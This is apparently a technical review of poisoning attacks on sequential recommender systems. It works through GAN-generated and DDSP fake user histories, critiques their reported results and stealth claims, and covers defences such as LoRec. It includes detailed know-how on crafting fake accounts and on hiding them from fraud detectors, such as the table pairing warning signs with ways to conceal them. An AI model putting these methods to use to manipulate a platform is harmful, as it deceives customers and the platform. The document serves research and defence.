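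Suppose a copy has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.6 and 0.2 with two other users' histories, and τ is 0.5. Dividing each similarity by τ and taking the exponential gives 4.95, 3.32 and 1.49. The partner's share of the total is 0.51, and the loss is the negative log of that share, 0.68. Training pulls the copy and its partner together and pushes the other two histories away, with more than twice as much force on the one with similarity 0.6 as on the one with 0.2.

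### What a fake history can change

In the masked task, the target can become a label wherever it appears, as with BERT4Rec. The contrastive task has no label for an attacker to set, so the target can gain only through its effect on the vectors.

If a fake history has ten items with the target t at the end, and training crops each copy to six consecutive items, only one of the five possible crops contains t. If training draws the two crops independently, exactly one of them contains t 32% of the time. Training then makes the model represent the crop with t more like the other crop, which contains only ordinary products. Real customers have histories like the second crop, so the model may start to treat t as a natural part of their shopping.

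If t were in fifth or sixth place, every crop would contain it. The model could then match the copies partly from the presence of t, and would learn less about how t relates to the other items. So the end of the history is a good place for t in this task too, at least when cropping produces the copies.

The exact order of items probably matters less here than in next-item training. A model trained to match a history with a partly shuffled copy learns to ignore small changes in order, so an attacker gains little by choosing which of two filler items comes first.

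The contrastive loss also works against the attacker. With a fake-user ratio of 1%, a batch of 256 histories contains only two or three fake ones, so training pushes each fake history away from histories that nearly all belong to real customers. The target item has to gain more from the items it shares a history with than it loses from this push.

Contrastive training may still help attackers overall. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that recommenders trained this way are more susceptible to poisoning, because the contrastive loss spreads vectors out more evenly. Without that loss, users' vectors tend to gather around those of popular items, which makes it hard for obscure products, the kind attackers usually promote, to reach anyone's list. But the paper concerns contrastive recommenders in general, so the effect may be larger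 or smaller in sequential ones.

### Imitating customers with a GAN

Wang and colleagues produce their fake histories with a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. It consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The *generator* writes histories, and the *discriminator* estimates the probability that a given history came from a real customer. In the original formulation of GANs, the two networks play the game

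$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{real}}\big[\log D(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim G}\big[\log(1 - D(s'))\big]$$

where $D(s)$ is the discriminator's estimate for history s. The discriminator tries to give real histories high values and generated ones low values, while the generator tries to write histories that the discriminator takes for real.

GANs first became popular for images, where the generator can adjust each pixel slightly in the direction that would fool the discriminator. It can't adjust clicks this way because they are discrete. SeqGAN, a 2017 method that Wang and colleagues cite, solves this by training the generator with reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's estimate as the reward.

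In the usual version of this game, nothing rewards the generator for promoting an item, so the promotion has to come from the target item, t. According to Zhao and colleagues, who later used the attack as a baseline in their work on dual promotion, the attack makes t the label of each fake sequence, which guarantees that it appears. If the generator produces [shampoo, conditioner, hair oil], the finished example teaches the model that t comes next.

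Fixing the target as the label also keeps the generator from learning to avoid it. An obscure product appears in very few real histories, so if it otherwise appeared in every generated one, the discriminator could use it to identify the fakes.

The 2021 attack alternated targets with unlikely items, whereas the GAN attack puts the target after a plausible history. Real customers have similar histories, so the victim model doesn't have to generalise from strange sequences to normal ones. But the target has to compete with other plausible next items for these customers, and the attacker has no copy of the victim model to find out where the competition is weakest.

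Attacking without queries saves a lot of work, but a GAN needs real histories to imitate. If they come from public product reviews, the fake users will resemble customers who write reviews more than those who don't. On a site that publishes no histories, the 2021 attacker could still have used the recommender's own recommendation lists.

### How much is "thousands of times"?

If the claim is true, the target was rarely recommended before the attack. A hit rate can't exceed 1, so it can rise 1,000-fold only if it starts at 0.001 or below, and 2,000-fold only if it starts at 0.0005 or below. In the usual filtered version of Beauty, which has 22,363 users, a hit rate of 0.0005 means the target appears in about 11 users' recommendation lists.

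As with the least popular targets of 2021, a ratio that starts near zero says little about the final result:

| Users who see the target before | Users who see it after | Increase | Share of all users after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 times | 4.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 times | 4.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 times | 4.5% |
| 0 | 1,000 | undefined | 4.5% |

All four attacks in this made-up example end with the same number of people seeing the target. An attacker could get the most impressive ratio just by targeting a more obscure product.

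Zhao and colleagues reported absolute hit rates in their re-test. They used the GAN attack on SASRec to promote one unpopular item, with a fake-user ratio of 1%, citing the 2023 paper as precedent for that ratio. On Beauty, this meant about 224 fake users. The target's HR@10 rose from 0.0001 to 0.0245, so it appeared in the top ten for about 548 people, up from about two. HR@20 rose from 0.0001 to 0.0529.

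HR@10 rose 245-fold, but this ratio is imprecise because the starting value was published as 0.0001. Before rounding, that value could have been anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.00015, which puts the real ratio between about 160 and 490. On CL4SRec, the attack reached a similar HR@10 of 0.0267, but no ratio can be calculated because the starting rate was too low to register.

A seller would probably care more about the gain of 2.4 percentage points, or about two and a half extra viewers for each fake account. Ten items drawn at random from the catalogue of 12,101 would include the target for about 18 users, so the attack did around 30 times better than chance. But almost 98% of users still didn't have the target in their top ten.

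These rates come from a different group's experiment, which used its own target and training settings, so the original attack may have done better or worse. The absolute effect in the re-test is still a more useful guide to the danger than a ratio whose denominator is close to zero.

### Would a platform notice?

According to the 2023 abstract, the attack is hard for platforms to detect and defend against. Imitating real customers should help it evade a detector that examines one history at a time, because the generator is trained to produce normal-looking histories.

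The attack doesn't hide the target's sudden jump in popularity, which is also a giveaway with LOKI. The target in the re-test came from the least popular group of products and gained about 224 fake buyers. The attacker could spread the purchases over several months, but the platform would then retrain on only part of the fake data each time.

The attack can also damage the recommender visibly. On Beauty, it cut CL4SRec's accuracy (HR@10) from 0.0756 to 0.0372, a loss of about half that would lead a platform to investigate. But the same attack barely changed CL4SRec's accuracy on Amazon's sports products.

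### Does the poison need pre-training?

A platform normally pre-trains and fine-tunes on the same activity log, so the fake histories enter both stages. The target item is also a label in next-item training, as in an attack on a recommender with no pre-training. A rise in the target's hit rate could therefore come from either stage or both.

The re-test suggests that the self-supervised task may contribute fairly little. SASRec doesn't have one, yet the attack raised its HR@10 on Beauty almost as high as CL4SRec's. The comparison is imperfect because the two recommenders also differ in accuracy, and CL4SRec trains on the recommendation and contrastive tasks together. But if contrastive learning were the main weakness, the gap would probably be much bigger.

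To separate the effects of the two stages, an experiment would have to put the fake users only in the pre-training data, then fine-tune on clean histories. Some of the poison's effect would probably fade during fine-tuning. SASRec draws one random wrong item for each training position. On Beauty, with each user's last two actions held back, there are about 131,000 positions, so a given product is the wrong answer about 11 times per pass over the data. A product with five purchases, the minimum in this dataset, is the right answer at most five times. Clean fine-tuning would therefore tend to lower an obscure target's score again, although a short run with small updates might leave much of the earlier change in place.

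Whether the poison survives fine-tuning matters most to a shop that fine-tunes a recommender another company pre-trained. If it does, the shop inherits the poison without ever holding the fake histories, so cleaning its own log won't remove it. A platform that runs both stages can at least delete fake users from its log and train again from the start.

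## Fake sequences designed to go unnoticed, 2025

Zhao and colleagues re-tested the GAN attack in the paper that introduced their own attack, DDSP (Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Sequential Poisoning). They argue that earlier attacks can be noticed because the recommender becomes less accurate after training on the fake data, and because the fake histories contain the target repeatedly, as the alternating histories of 2021 did by design. DDSP addresses the first problem with a new loss for training the attacker's surrogate, and the second with a generator that never uses an item twice in the same history.

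DDSP promoted its targets better than competing attacks did in most tests. It is much less clear whether it would go unnoticed, because Zhao and colleagues didn't run a detector on it. Their main evidence of stealth is the victim model's accuracy.

### Why attack losses demote other items

SASRec scores item i for user u with the dot product of two vectors, $\hat{y}_{ui} = e_u^\top e_i$. A common attack loss compares the target t with every item in $\Gamma_u$, the list of items that the surrogate recommends to the user:

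$$L_{\text{pair}} = \sum_u \sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} g(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{ut}), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x/b}}$$

The function g is close to 1 when item i is far ahead of the target and close to 0 when the target is far ahead. The width b sets how quickly g changes in between.

For one user and one item, let Δ be the gap $\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{ut}$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{pair}}}{\partial e_t} = -g'(\Delta)\,e_u, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{pair}}}{\partial e_i} = +g'(\Delta)\,e_u$$

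The slope g′ is always positive, and training moves each vector against its gradient. So relative to the user's vector, the target's vector moves closer and item i's vector moves away by the same amount. This raises the target's score and lowers item i's score.

Ordinary training does the opposite to items the user chose, so the two losses conflict. Another common attack loss, which raises the target's softmax probability over the whole catalogue, has the same problem. It lowers every other item's score in proportion to that item's probability, so the items at the top of the list lose the most.

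Zhao and colleagues call the items in $\Gamma_u$ the user's preferred items, but the term is too strong. In their tests on Beauty, the clean SASRec model's top ten contained the user's next item for only about 8% of users. Most of the items that the attack loss pushes down have no effect on measured accuracy.

### Does the new loss promote both?

DDSP replaces the pairwise loss with the squared gap between the scores:

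$$L_{\text{atk}} = \sum_u \sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} (\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{ut})^2$$

Zhao and colleagues say that this promotes the target and the preferred items at the same time, but the gradients are $2\Delta e_u$ for item i and $-2\Delta e_u$ for the target, so the two scores still move in opposite directions.

Suppose the preferred item scores 2, the target scores 0, the user's vector has length 1 and the step size is 0.1. Then Δ is 2, and one step changes each score by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4.

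| | Preferred item | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0 |
| After one step on the pairwise loss, with b = 1 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| After one step on the squared loss | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Both losses lower the preferred item's score, and in this example the new loss lowers it much more. The size of the difference depends on b and the step size, but the new loss lowers the score more whatever their values. If the target had the higher score, the squared loss would raise the preferred item's score and lower the target's. It never raises both scores, because their sum stays at 2 until each reaches 1.

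This calculation holds the user's vector fixed. In SASRec, the user's vector also moves away from the preferred item's vector and towards the target's. If the two item vectors have the same length, this movement also lowers the preferred item's score and raises the target's.

With a longer list, each preferred item's score falls less. If ten preferred items all score 2 and the target scores 0, repeated small steps bring all eleven to about 1.82, so each preferred item drops by only 0.18. But if the preferred items score 3, 2 and 1, with the target again at 0, all four would end up at 1.5. The loss is zero only when all the items tie, so minimizing it alone would erase the order of the user's recommendations.

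### What could keep accuracy up

One advantage of the squared loss is that its gradient is zero once the target has caught up with an item, and pulls the target back if it overshoots. The pairwise loss keeps pushing the other items down even after the target has overtaken them, although the push weakens as the lead grows.

The surrogate also continues to train on real histories with an ordinary recommendation loss. DDSP minimises the sum

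$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{atk}} + \eta L_{\text{reg}}$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ pulls each user's actual items back up. The last term is contrastive:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} \log \frac{\exp(e_t^\top e_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_t^\top e_k/\tau)}$$

Here k runs over the whole catalogue and τ is the temperature, as in contrastive pre-training. The term pulls the target's vector towards those of the recommended items and pushes it away from the rest. The weight η is 0.01, the smallest value that Zhao and colleagues tried.

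All of this happens inside the attacker's surrogate, though. The platform trains the victim on a mixture of real and fake histories using its own loss, not $L_{\text{atk}}$. The new loss can protect the victim's accuracy only indirectly, through the histories that the surrogate generates. If the surrogate stays accurate, my best guess is that these histories mostly contain ordinary sequences of purchases, which add few false patterns to the victim's training data.

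Zhao and colleagues also use the new loss to avoid the two-level problem. DDSP first trains the surrogate on the public histories. It then alternates between generating a set of fake histories and retraining the surrogate on both real and fake data, using the combined loss, until that loss converges.

This takes much less computation than searching over fake histories, but it doesn't test whether those histories would promote the target on their own. The surrogate learns to recommend the target because $L_{\text{atk}}$ trains it to. The platform will train its model on the fake data with the ordinary loss alone, and no step in the loop does this with a clean surrogate. The attack works if histories generated by a model that already favours the target can pass that preference on to the platform's model.

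### Writing a history without repeats

DDSP writes each fake history with *beam search*, which keeps several unfinished versions at once instead of committing to the best item at every click:

1. Start with a random item from the catalogue.
2. Ask the surrogate what it would recommend after each of the versions kept so far.
3. Extend every version with every recommended item that it doesn't already contain.
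4. Score all the extended versions and keep the best B.
5. Repeat until the histories are full, then use the one with the highest score.

With B = 1 this becomes a greedy search that takes the best item each time. Zhao and colleagues tested both.

The score combines relevance with diversity:

$$r(s) = \frac{1-\lambda}{|s|} \sum_{i \in s} \hat{y}_{ui} + \lambda\, f_{\text{div}}(s)$$

where $f_{\text{div}}$ is the average distance between the vectors of two items in the history s. Say the history contains one item with a score of 0.8. One candidate has a score of 0.9 and lies at a distance of 0.2, and another has a score of 0.7 and lies at a distance of 1. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.785 and 0.775, so the similar item wins. With λ = 0.5 they are 0.525 and 0.875, and the more distant item wins easily. Zhao and colleagues found that moderate values of λ worked best, while large ones broke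 up the associations between the target and relevant items.

The ban on reusing items already guarantees that the target appears at most once per fake user. The diversity term instead spreads out the other items so that the target occurs alongside more of the catalogue. It may even penalize the target, since the contrastive term pulls the target's vector close to those of the recommended items.

The generator also does not guarantee that the target item appears. The item is included only if the surrogate recommends it and the search then keeps it, whereas the 2023 attack made it the label of every fake sequence. The search also determines the item's position in the history.

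Diverse sequences are not necessarily realistic, either. Someone shopping for hair products may well buy five similar ones in a row, which a generator that favours distant items would avoid. A sequence with no repeated items looks natural in product reviews, since few people review the same shampoo twice, but it would look odd in a log of songs or groceries.

The score also measures diversity only within a history. Nothing in the published algorithm is random once the starting item is fixed, so two fake users who start from the same product get identical histories. With 224 fake users and 12,101 products, there should be about two such pairs. Histories that start from different products could also converge on the same high-scoring items, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the fake users overlap.

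### Tests on three Amazon datasets

Zhao and colleagues trained a SASRec surrogate on 10% of the real interactions. They attacked another SASRec model and CL4SRec, which adds contrastive learning. They used three sets of Amazon reviews and promoted one unpopular item, averaging the results over five runs.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | Fake users at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 22,363 | 12,101 | 198,502 | 224 |
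| Sports and Outdoors | 35,598 | 18,357 | 296,337 | 356 |
| Toys and Games | 19,412 | 11,924 | 167,597 | 194 |

The fake users had as many interactions on average as real ones, about nine on Beauty. That makes 1% a fairer measure of the budget here than in the 2021 experiments. (The published algorithm fills each history to its maximum length, which is 50 for the recommenders, so the two descriptions don't quite agree.)

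The baselines include random fake users and a bandwagon attack, which pairs the target with popular items. In GTA, fake users click on the target and on items that a model expects them to rate highly. CLeaR, from *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, is meant to spread the model's vectors more evenly while raising the target's visibility. It wasn't designed for sequences. The last baseline is the GAN attack of 2023.

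These are the target's HR@10 scores, with a dash where the published value was too low to register:

| Victim and dataset | Clean | Random | Bandwagon | GTA | CLeaR | GAN, 2023 | DDSP, greedy | DDSP, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, Beauty | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0047 | 0.0351 | 0.0245 | 0.0404 | 0.0429 |
| CL4SRec, Beauty | – | – | 0.0006 | 0.0043 | 0.0034 | 0.0267 | 0.0303 | 0.0317 |
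| SASRec, Sports | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0087 | 0.0298 | 0.0287 | 0.0546 | 0.0594 |
| CL4SRec, Sports | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.0031 | 0.0185 | 0.0327 | 0.0402 | 0.0407 |
| SASRec, Toys | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0113 | 0.0226 | 0.0430 | 0.0440 | 0.0466 |
| CL4SRec, Toys | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0108 | 0.0197 | 0.0406 | 0.0402 | 0.0432 |

For SASRec on Beauty, the beam version of DDSP increased the number of users with the target in their top ten from about two to about 959, a gain of more than four users per fake account. The target also tended to rank near the top of those lists. Its NDCG@10 was 0.0237, which works out to an average credit of 0.55 per hit, slightly more than the credit for third place. The GAN attack averaged 0.44 per hit.

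Zhao and colleagues also report HR@20 and NDCG at both list lengths. Counting those, one of the two versions of DDSP had the best result in 22 of 24 comparisons. Both exceptions were for HR@20 on Toys, where the GAN attack reached 0.0805 on SASRec and 0.0727 on CL4SRec, compared with at most 0.0730 and 0.0677 for DDSP. The GAN attack also narrowly beat the greedy version's HR@10 for CL4SRec on Toys. On that dataset, the GAN attack seems to get the target item into more lists, but at lower positions.

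The lead over the GAN attack is large on Sports and for SASRec on Beauty, but small on Toys. The comparison uses one target item per dataset, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the results varied over the five runs. CLeaR's results also give some reason for caution about individual figures, because the attack was built to exploit contrastive recommenders but did worse on CL4SRec than on SASRec in all three datasets, by a factor of ten on Beauty.

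The comparison also leaves out LOKI and the 2021 alternating attack. Omitting the alternating attack matters more, because repetition of the target is one of the two faults DDSP is supposed to fix. Zhao and colleagues don't count how often the target appears in any attack's fake histories.

### Random fake users cost as much accuracy

The same experiments measured HR@10 for users' real next items:

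| Victim and dataset | Clean | Random | Bandwagon | GTA | CLeaR | GAN, 2023 | DDSP, greedy | DDSP, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, Beauty | 0.0770 | 0.0730 | 0.0742 | 0.0724 | 0.0727 | 0.0711 | 0.0744 | 0.0732 |
| CL4SRec, Beauty | 0.0756 | 0.0727 | 0.0720 | 0.0741 | 0.0724 | 0.0372 | 0.0742 | 0.0733 |
| SASRec, Sports | 0.0368 | 0.0350 | 0.0357 | 0.0342 | 0.0348 | 0.0359 | 0.0363 | 0.0355 |
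| CL4SRec, Sports | 0.0369 | 0.0348 | 0.0359 | 0.0369 | 0.0365 | 0.0362 | 0.0368 | 0.0364 |
| SASRec, Toys | 0.0833 | 0.0801 | 0.0815 | 0.0817 | 0.0813 | 0.0825 | 0.0825 | 0.0817 |
| CL4SRec, Toys | 0.0827 | 0.0798 | 0.0806 | 0.0804 | 0.0797 | 0.0797 | 0.0808 | 0.0800 |

Zhao and colleagues claim that DDSP has the lowest impact on accuracy. This is nearly true of the greedy version, which has the lowest impact of any attack, or ties for it, in every test except CL4SRec on Sports. The beam version promotes the target best but never has the lowest impact on accuracy. For SASRec on Beauty, it did more damage than even the bandwagon attack.

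Random fake users did not help the target on Beauty, but SASRec's accuracy still fell to 0.0730, compared with 0.0732 after DDSP's beam attack, a difference of four or five people out of 22,363. Over all six combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 0.0028 with random fake users, 0.0020 with the beam attack and 0.0012 with the greedy attack.

The random attack has no attack loss and promotes nothing, but it lowers accuracy more on average than DDSP does, so the conflict between losses can't be the main reason that accuracy falls. Adding 1% of meaningless histories seems to be enough to lower it. DDSP's histories are probably less harmful because DDSP uses the surrogate to select items that plausibly go together.

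A rough calculation supports this. When the target enters a user's top ten, it pushes out one other item. On Beauty, each place in the clean top ten held the right item for about 0.77% of users on average, and the last place should do worse than that. Even at 0.77%, pushing out one item for 4.29% of users (959 people) would lower HR@10 by about 0.0003, less than a tenth of the measured drop of 0.0038. An attacker could in principle reach the same number of people with almost no loss of accuracy.

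Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of stealth. By that standard, the random attack on Beauty is more conspicuous than one that puts an obscure product in front of 959 people. A platform also doesn't have the clean model for comparison. It sees only that this week's model is slightly worse than last week's, which could happen for many reasons. A sudden loss of 5% might well lead someone to investigate, but a smaller loss wouldn't mean the fake accounts were hard to find.

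The GAN attack caused a very large loss of accuracy in only one of six cases, CL4SRec on Beauty. Without the results of the individual runs, it's hard to know whether CL4SRec lost half its accuracy every time or a few failed training runs pulled the average down. For SASRec on Sports and Toys, the GAN attack left accuracy slightly higher than DDSP's beam version did.

### Stronger attacks still cost more

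Within DDSP, stronger promotion did come with lower accuracy. In all six cases, switching from greedy to beam search raised the target's HR@10 (by 0.0025 on average) and lowered accuracy (by 0.0008 on average). Zhao and colleagues also found that raising the fake-user ratio from 1% to 3% strengthened the attack and further reduced accuracy.

*PARL*, an attack on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, addresses the same trade-off more directly. It aims to improve the target's rank while holding the other items' ranks fixed. They can't all stay fixed, because raising the target pushes at least one other item down, but an attack can preserve the other items' relative order. DDSP's squared loss isn't designed to preserve that order, and it reaches its minimum when scores are tied.

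### Which part of DDSP does the work?

Zhao and colleagues tested DDSP with some of its parts removed. The results for the full attack mostly match the greedy version. These are the target's HR@10 scores:

| Victim and dataset | Squared loss only | With the contrastive term | With diversity as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, Beauty | 0.0303 | 0.0334 | 0.0404 |
| CL4SRec, Beauty | 0.0198 | 0.0289 | 0.0303 |
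| SASRec, Sports | 0.0348 | 0.0461 | 0.0546 |
| CL4SRec, Sports | 0.0332 | 0.0331 | 0.0402 |
| SASRec, Toys | 0.0406 | 0.0410 | 0.0402 |
| CL4SRec, Toys | 0.0388 | 0.0377 | 0.0402 |

The simplest version achieves about 80% of the full attack's average. The contrastive term adds an average of 0.0038 and the diversity-aware generator adds 0.0043. For SASRec on Toys, diversity appears to make the attack slightly worse, but this may be a copying error. The main results give 0.0440 for the greedy version, while this table gives 0.0402.

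None of the parts made much difference to accuracy. For SASRec on Beauty, accuracy was 0.0738 with only the squared loss and 0.0744 with all the parts. The test doesn't show how much of the generator's benefit comes from banning repeats and how much from the diversity score.

Every version in the table uses the squared loss. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with CW loss, which only requires the target to outrank the last item in the list, both promotion and accuracy were worse. This is evidence that the squared loss works in practice, but CW loss is a weak baseline. They didn't test DDSP with the pairwise or whole-catalogue loss, even though the gradients of those losses were their reason for designing a new one.

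They also plotted ten users from the Beauty dataset with t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional vectors into two dimensions. CLeaR put users closer to the target but further from the items they chose, while DDSP kept them near both. Ten users is a very small sample, and t-SNE often distorts distances. CLeaR also had the lower hit rate on that dataset, so closeness to the target in the plot evidently didn't determine which users were shown it.

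### Other ways to judge stealth

A year later, DDSP's lead author took almost the opposite approach to writing fake histories. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, the generator picks each item from the surrogate's recommendations, the target items and the most popular 10% of items. It adds each candidate to the history in turn, converts the result to a text vector, and keeps the item that brings this vector closest to the average vector for real users' histories.

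This makes fake users resemble real ones instead of making them diverse. Steering them all towards the same average could make them suspiciously alike, since real users differ from each other, even though resemblance sounds like a better way to avoid attention. The published selection rule doesn't forbid repeats or give the target extra weight. The paper describes DDSP but doesn't test it as a baseline, so the two approaches haven't been compared.

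In their 2026 work on copying recommenders, Zhang and colleagues judged stealth by whether the added items suited the user. In their example, the attacker wants to recommend *Montana* (1998) to a MovieLens user who mostly watched films from the 1990s. They argue that their method preserves the user's tastes in genre and period. This test is closer to what a moderator would look at than a change in HR@10, but the evidence is one user and the researchers' own judgement.

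A more direct test is to run a detector and count how many fake users it catches. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) did this for an attack on recommenders that generate item codes. A fraud detector set to flag 1% of real users caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones, hardly better than picking accounts at random. The paper's baselines included an adapted DDSP, but it was compared only on how well it promoted the target.

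## Detecting fake sequences and repairing poisoned models, 2024 to 2026

A platform can remove fake histories before training, reduce their influence during training, or repair a model that has already learned from them. Researchers have proposed defences of all three kinds but have done little to test them against the attacks described so far. The experiments with LoRec, STOP and DITaR, the main defences below, include no fake users whose clicks follow a planned order.

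### What detectors look at

According to *IndirectAD*, early detectors passed hand-designed features of each user's profile to a standard classifier. Later ones use recurrent networks to read the sequence of a user's actions, or graph networks to spread suspicion between accounts that share items. Other detectors look at clock times. An attacker can try to hide each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Typical warning sign | How to hide it |
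|---|---|---|
| Items in a history | The same obscure product again and again | Use the target once, among items that suit it |
| Links between users and items | A group of accounts with many items in common | Use fewer accounts with different items |
| Order of the items | Steps that real customers hardly ever take | Follow a recommender's suggestions |
| Clock times | A burst of purchases of one item | Spread the purchases out |

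To use order, a platform can compute how surprising a history is to a next-item model. For a history of T items, the average surprise is

$$S = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\log p(i_{k+1} \mid i_1, \dots, i_k)$$

A step to an item with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. If a model gave all 54,542 Beauty products equal probability, every step would have a surprise of 10.9. The alternating histories of 2021 should score high because they keep jumping between the target and items that don't fit it. The platform would need to score suspect histories with a model that hasn't trained on them, such as last month's model, because a poisoned model has already been trained to predict the target.

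Attackers can also use the order of items. If they build fake histories from a copied recommender's lists, every step is plausible, so the surprise is low. It may even be too low to pass for a real customer's. In the DDSP experiments, the clean SASRec model's top ten contained a real customer's next purchase only about 8% of the time. If a fake user always picks from the top ten of a copy that shares half its top ten with the platform's model, at least half of the fake user's steps should land in the platform's top ten.

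If steps were independent, only about 0.2% of real customers would have four or more such hits in eight steps, compared with more than 60% of these fake users. Real customers vary more than this calculation assumes, and an attacker could draw from further down the list. But a platform should be suspicious of unusually predictable histories as well as ones that make no sense.

A pair of items that recurs too often can also reveal fake users. *IndirectAD* acknowledges that its fake users may stand out if they combine the trigger item and the target too regularly. If only 20 accounts buy the trigger and then the target, that pair occurs almost three times as often as the average product in the 2021 version of the Beauty dataset.

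### Random fake users barely change accuracy

Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, studied fake users who clicked on random items, popular items, unpopular items or films of a single genre. Their clicks were not optimised, and they had no target item to promote. Betello added between 1% and 20% fake users to two MovieLens datasets and two sets of Foursquare check-ins, from New York and Tokyo, then retrained SASRec and GRU4Rec.

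Accuracy for real users changed little. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, for example, GRU4Rec's NDCG@20 stayed between about 0.395 and 0.43 even with one fake user for every five real ones. In a few cases accuracy rose slightly.

The recommendation lists changed much more. Betello measured this partly with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of different items across both. For GRU4Rec on MovieLens-1M, the index was about 0.35 for the top 20, so the lists before and after shared about ten items. For SASRec on Foursquare Tokyo, the lists shared almost none.

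It isn't clear that the fake users caused most of this. Retraining a neural network from a different random starting point can also change its lists, and Betello doesn't compare two clean models with each other. The results give some reason to suspect retraining. On MovieLens-1M, the overlap was almost the same with 1% fake users as with 20%, and on Tokyo it was close to zero throughout. If fake clicks were the main cause, more of them should do more damage, as they did in the single-genre tests on the smaller MovieLens dataset.

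Unpopular items also remained rare in the recommendations, even when the fake users favoured them. A platform that monitors only accuracy would probably miss these accounts, but one that raises an alarm whenever its recommendation lists change might raise one after every retraining.

### How LoRec turns a judgement into a weight

*LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to help set each user's weight in training. It gradually reduces the weight of suspicious users without having to label anyone fake, so misjudging a real customer does less harm than banning them would.

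LoRec's first source of evidence is the recommender itself. At each position in a user's history, the recommender has one vector for the item the user clicked and another that it uses to predict the next click. LoRec joins the two, and a small attention network processes the joined vectors in order and summarises them as a vector $r_u$. Because the network's input includes both the predictions and the clicks that followed, it can learn to detect unlikely clicks. A final layer turns $r_u$ into $p_u$, the estimated probability that user $u$ is fake.

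The second source is Llama 2, a language model from 2023. LoRec prompts it to estimate how likely a user is to be a fraudster from a list of the user's items, described by features such as title and category. LoRec then compresses the model's output into a vector $l_u$, and training pulls $r_u$ and $l_u$ towards each other. The detector can therefore draw on general knowledge about what odd shopping looks like, which it couldn't learn from item numbers.

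The detector also needs examples of fakes. Zhang and colleagues generate them with the bandwagon attack, which mixes targets with popular items, and add one for every ten users on the platform. They label these fakes 1 and all the platform's users 0, although some of those users may be fake too. The loss includes an extra term meant to discourage extreme estimates for the platform's users. As published, the term has the opposite effect, because $\log p_u + \log(1-p_u)$ falls without limit as $p_u$ approaches 0 or 1. The formula is probably missing a minus sign.

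LoRec keeps a counter $\xi_u$ for each user, which starts at the same value $\hat{\xi}$ for everyone. At each update, it compares $p_u$ with the average over all users. A user above the average loses one point. The others share the lost points equally, so the total stays the same. The user's weight is

$$w_u = \frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\hat{\xi})}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

and LoRec multiplies the user's training loss by this weight. Suppose the counters start at 0 and 200 of 1,000 users are above average at each update. Those 200 lose a point each and the other 800 gain a quarter of a point. After five updates, the weights are:

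| Times above average | Counter | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.01 |

Users who always look suspicious have almost no influence on the model, but a real customer who looks suspicious only once keeps a normal weight.

Even on a platform with no fakes, some users look more suspicious than average, so LoRec may reduce the influence of customers with unusual tastes. This didn't hurt overall accuracy on MIND, a dataset of news readers, where HR@10 on clean data was 11.33% with LoRec and 11.29% without it. However, that average can hide worse recommendations for a minority of users.

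Zhang and colleagues also prove that the fake users' weights fall on average, but the proof assumes that fake users have a higher average $p_u$ than real users. If the fakes looked less suspicious than real users, with fewer of them above the average, the same rule would raise their weights. PUDA, the 2026 attack that steers every fake history towards the average real one, would be a good test of this.

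### Which attacks did LoRec stop?

Zhang and colleagues tested LoRec on MIND and on Amazon reviews of games and art supplies. The attacks used a fake-user ratio of 1% to promote five very unpopular items. The table gives the percentage of users whose top 50 recommendations included a target item when SASRec was the attacked model. The adversarial training is Yue and colleagues' 2022 defence against profile pollution.

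| Dataset and attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Language model only | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, random | 0.889 | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.068 |
| Games, bandwagon | 0.904 | 1.170 | 0.235 | 0.105 |
| Games, DP | 0.458 | 0.336 | 0.319 | 0.103 |
| Games, Rev | 0.858 | 0.713 | 0.432 | 0.080 |
| Arts, random | 5.646 | 3.520 | 1.338 | 0.576 |
| Arts, bandwagon | 4.078 | 4.659 | 0.679 | 0.436 |
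| Arts, DP | 1.978 | 1.886 | 0.790 | 0.440 |
| MIND, random | 0.215 | 0.141 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| MIND, bandwagon | 0.259 | 0.319 | 0.219 | 0.012 |
| MIND, DP | 0.099 | 0.127 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

LoRec reduced the effect of every attack by more than three quarters. Adversarial training sometimes made the attacks stronger, which supports the earlier suspicion that defences against altered inputs may not stop fake users. The detector that used only the language model's output did better than adversarial training in every test, so the language model seems to contribute useful information. Larger versions of Llama 2 generally helped more, and a current model might do better.

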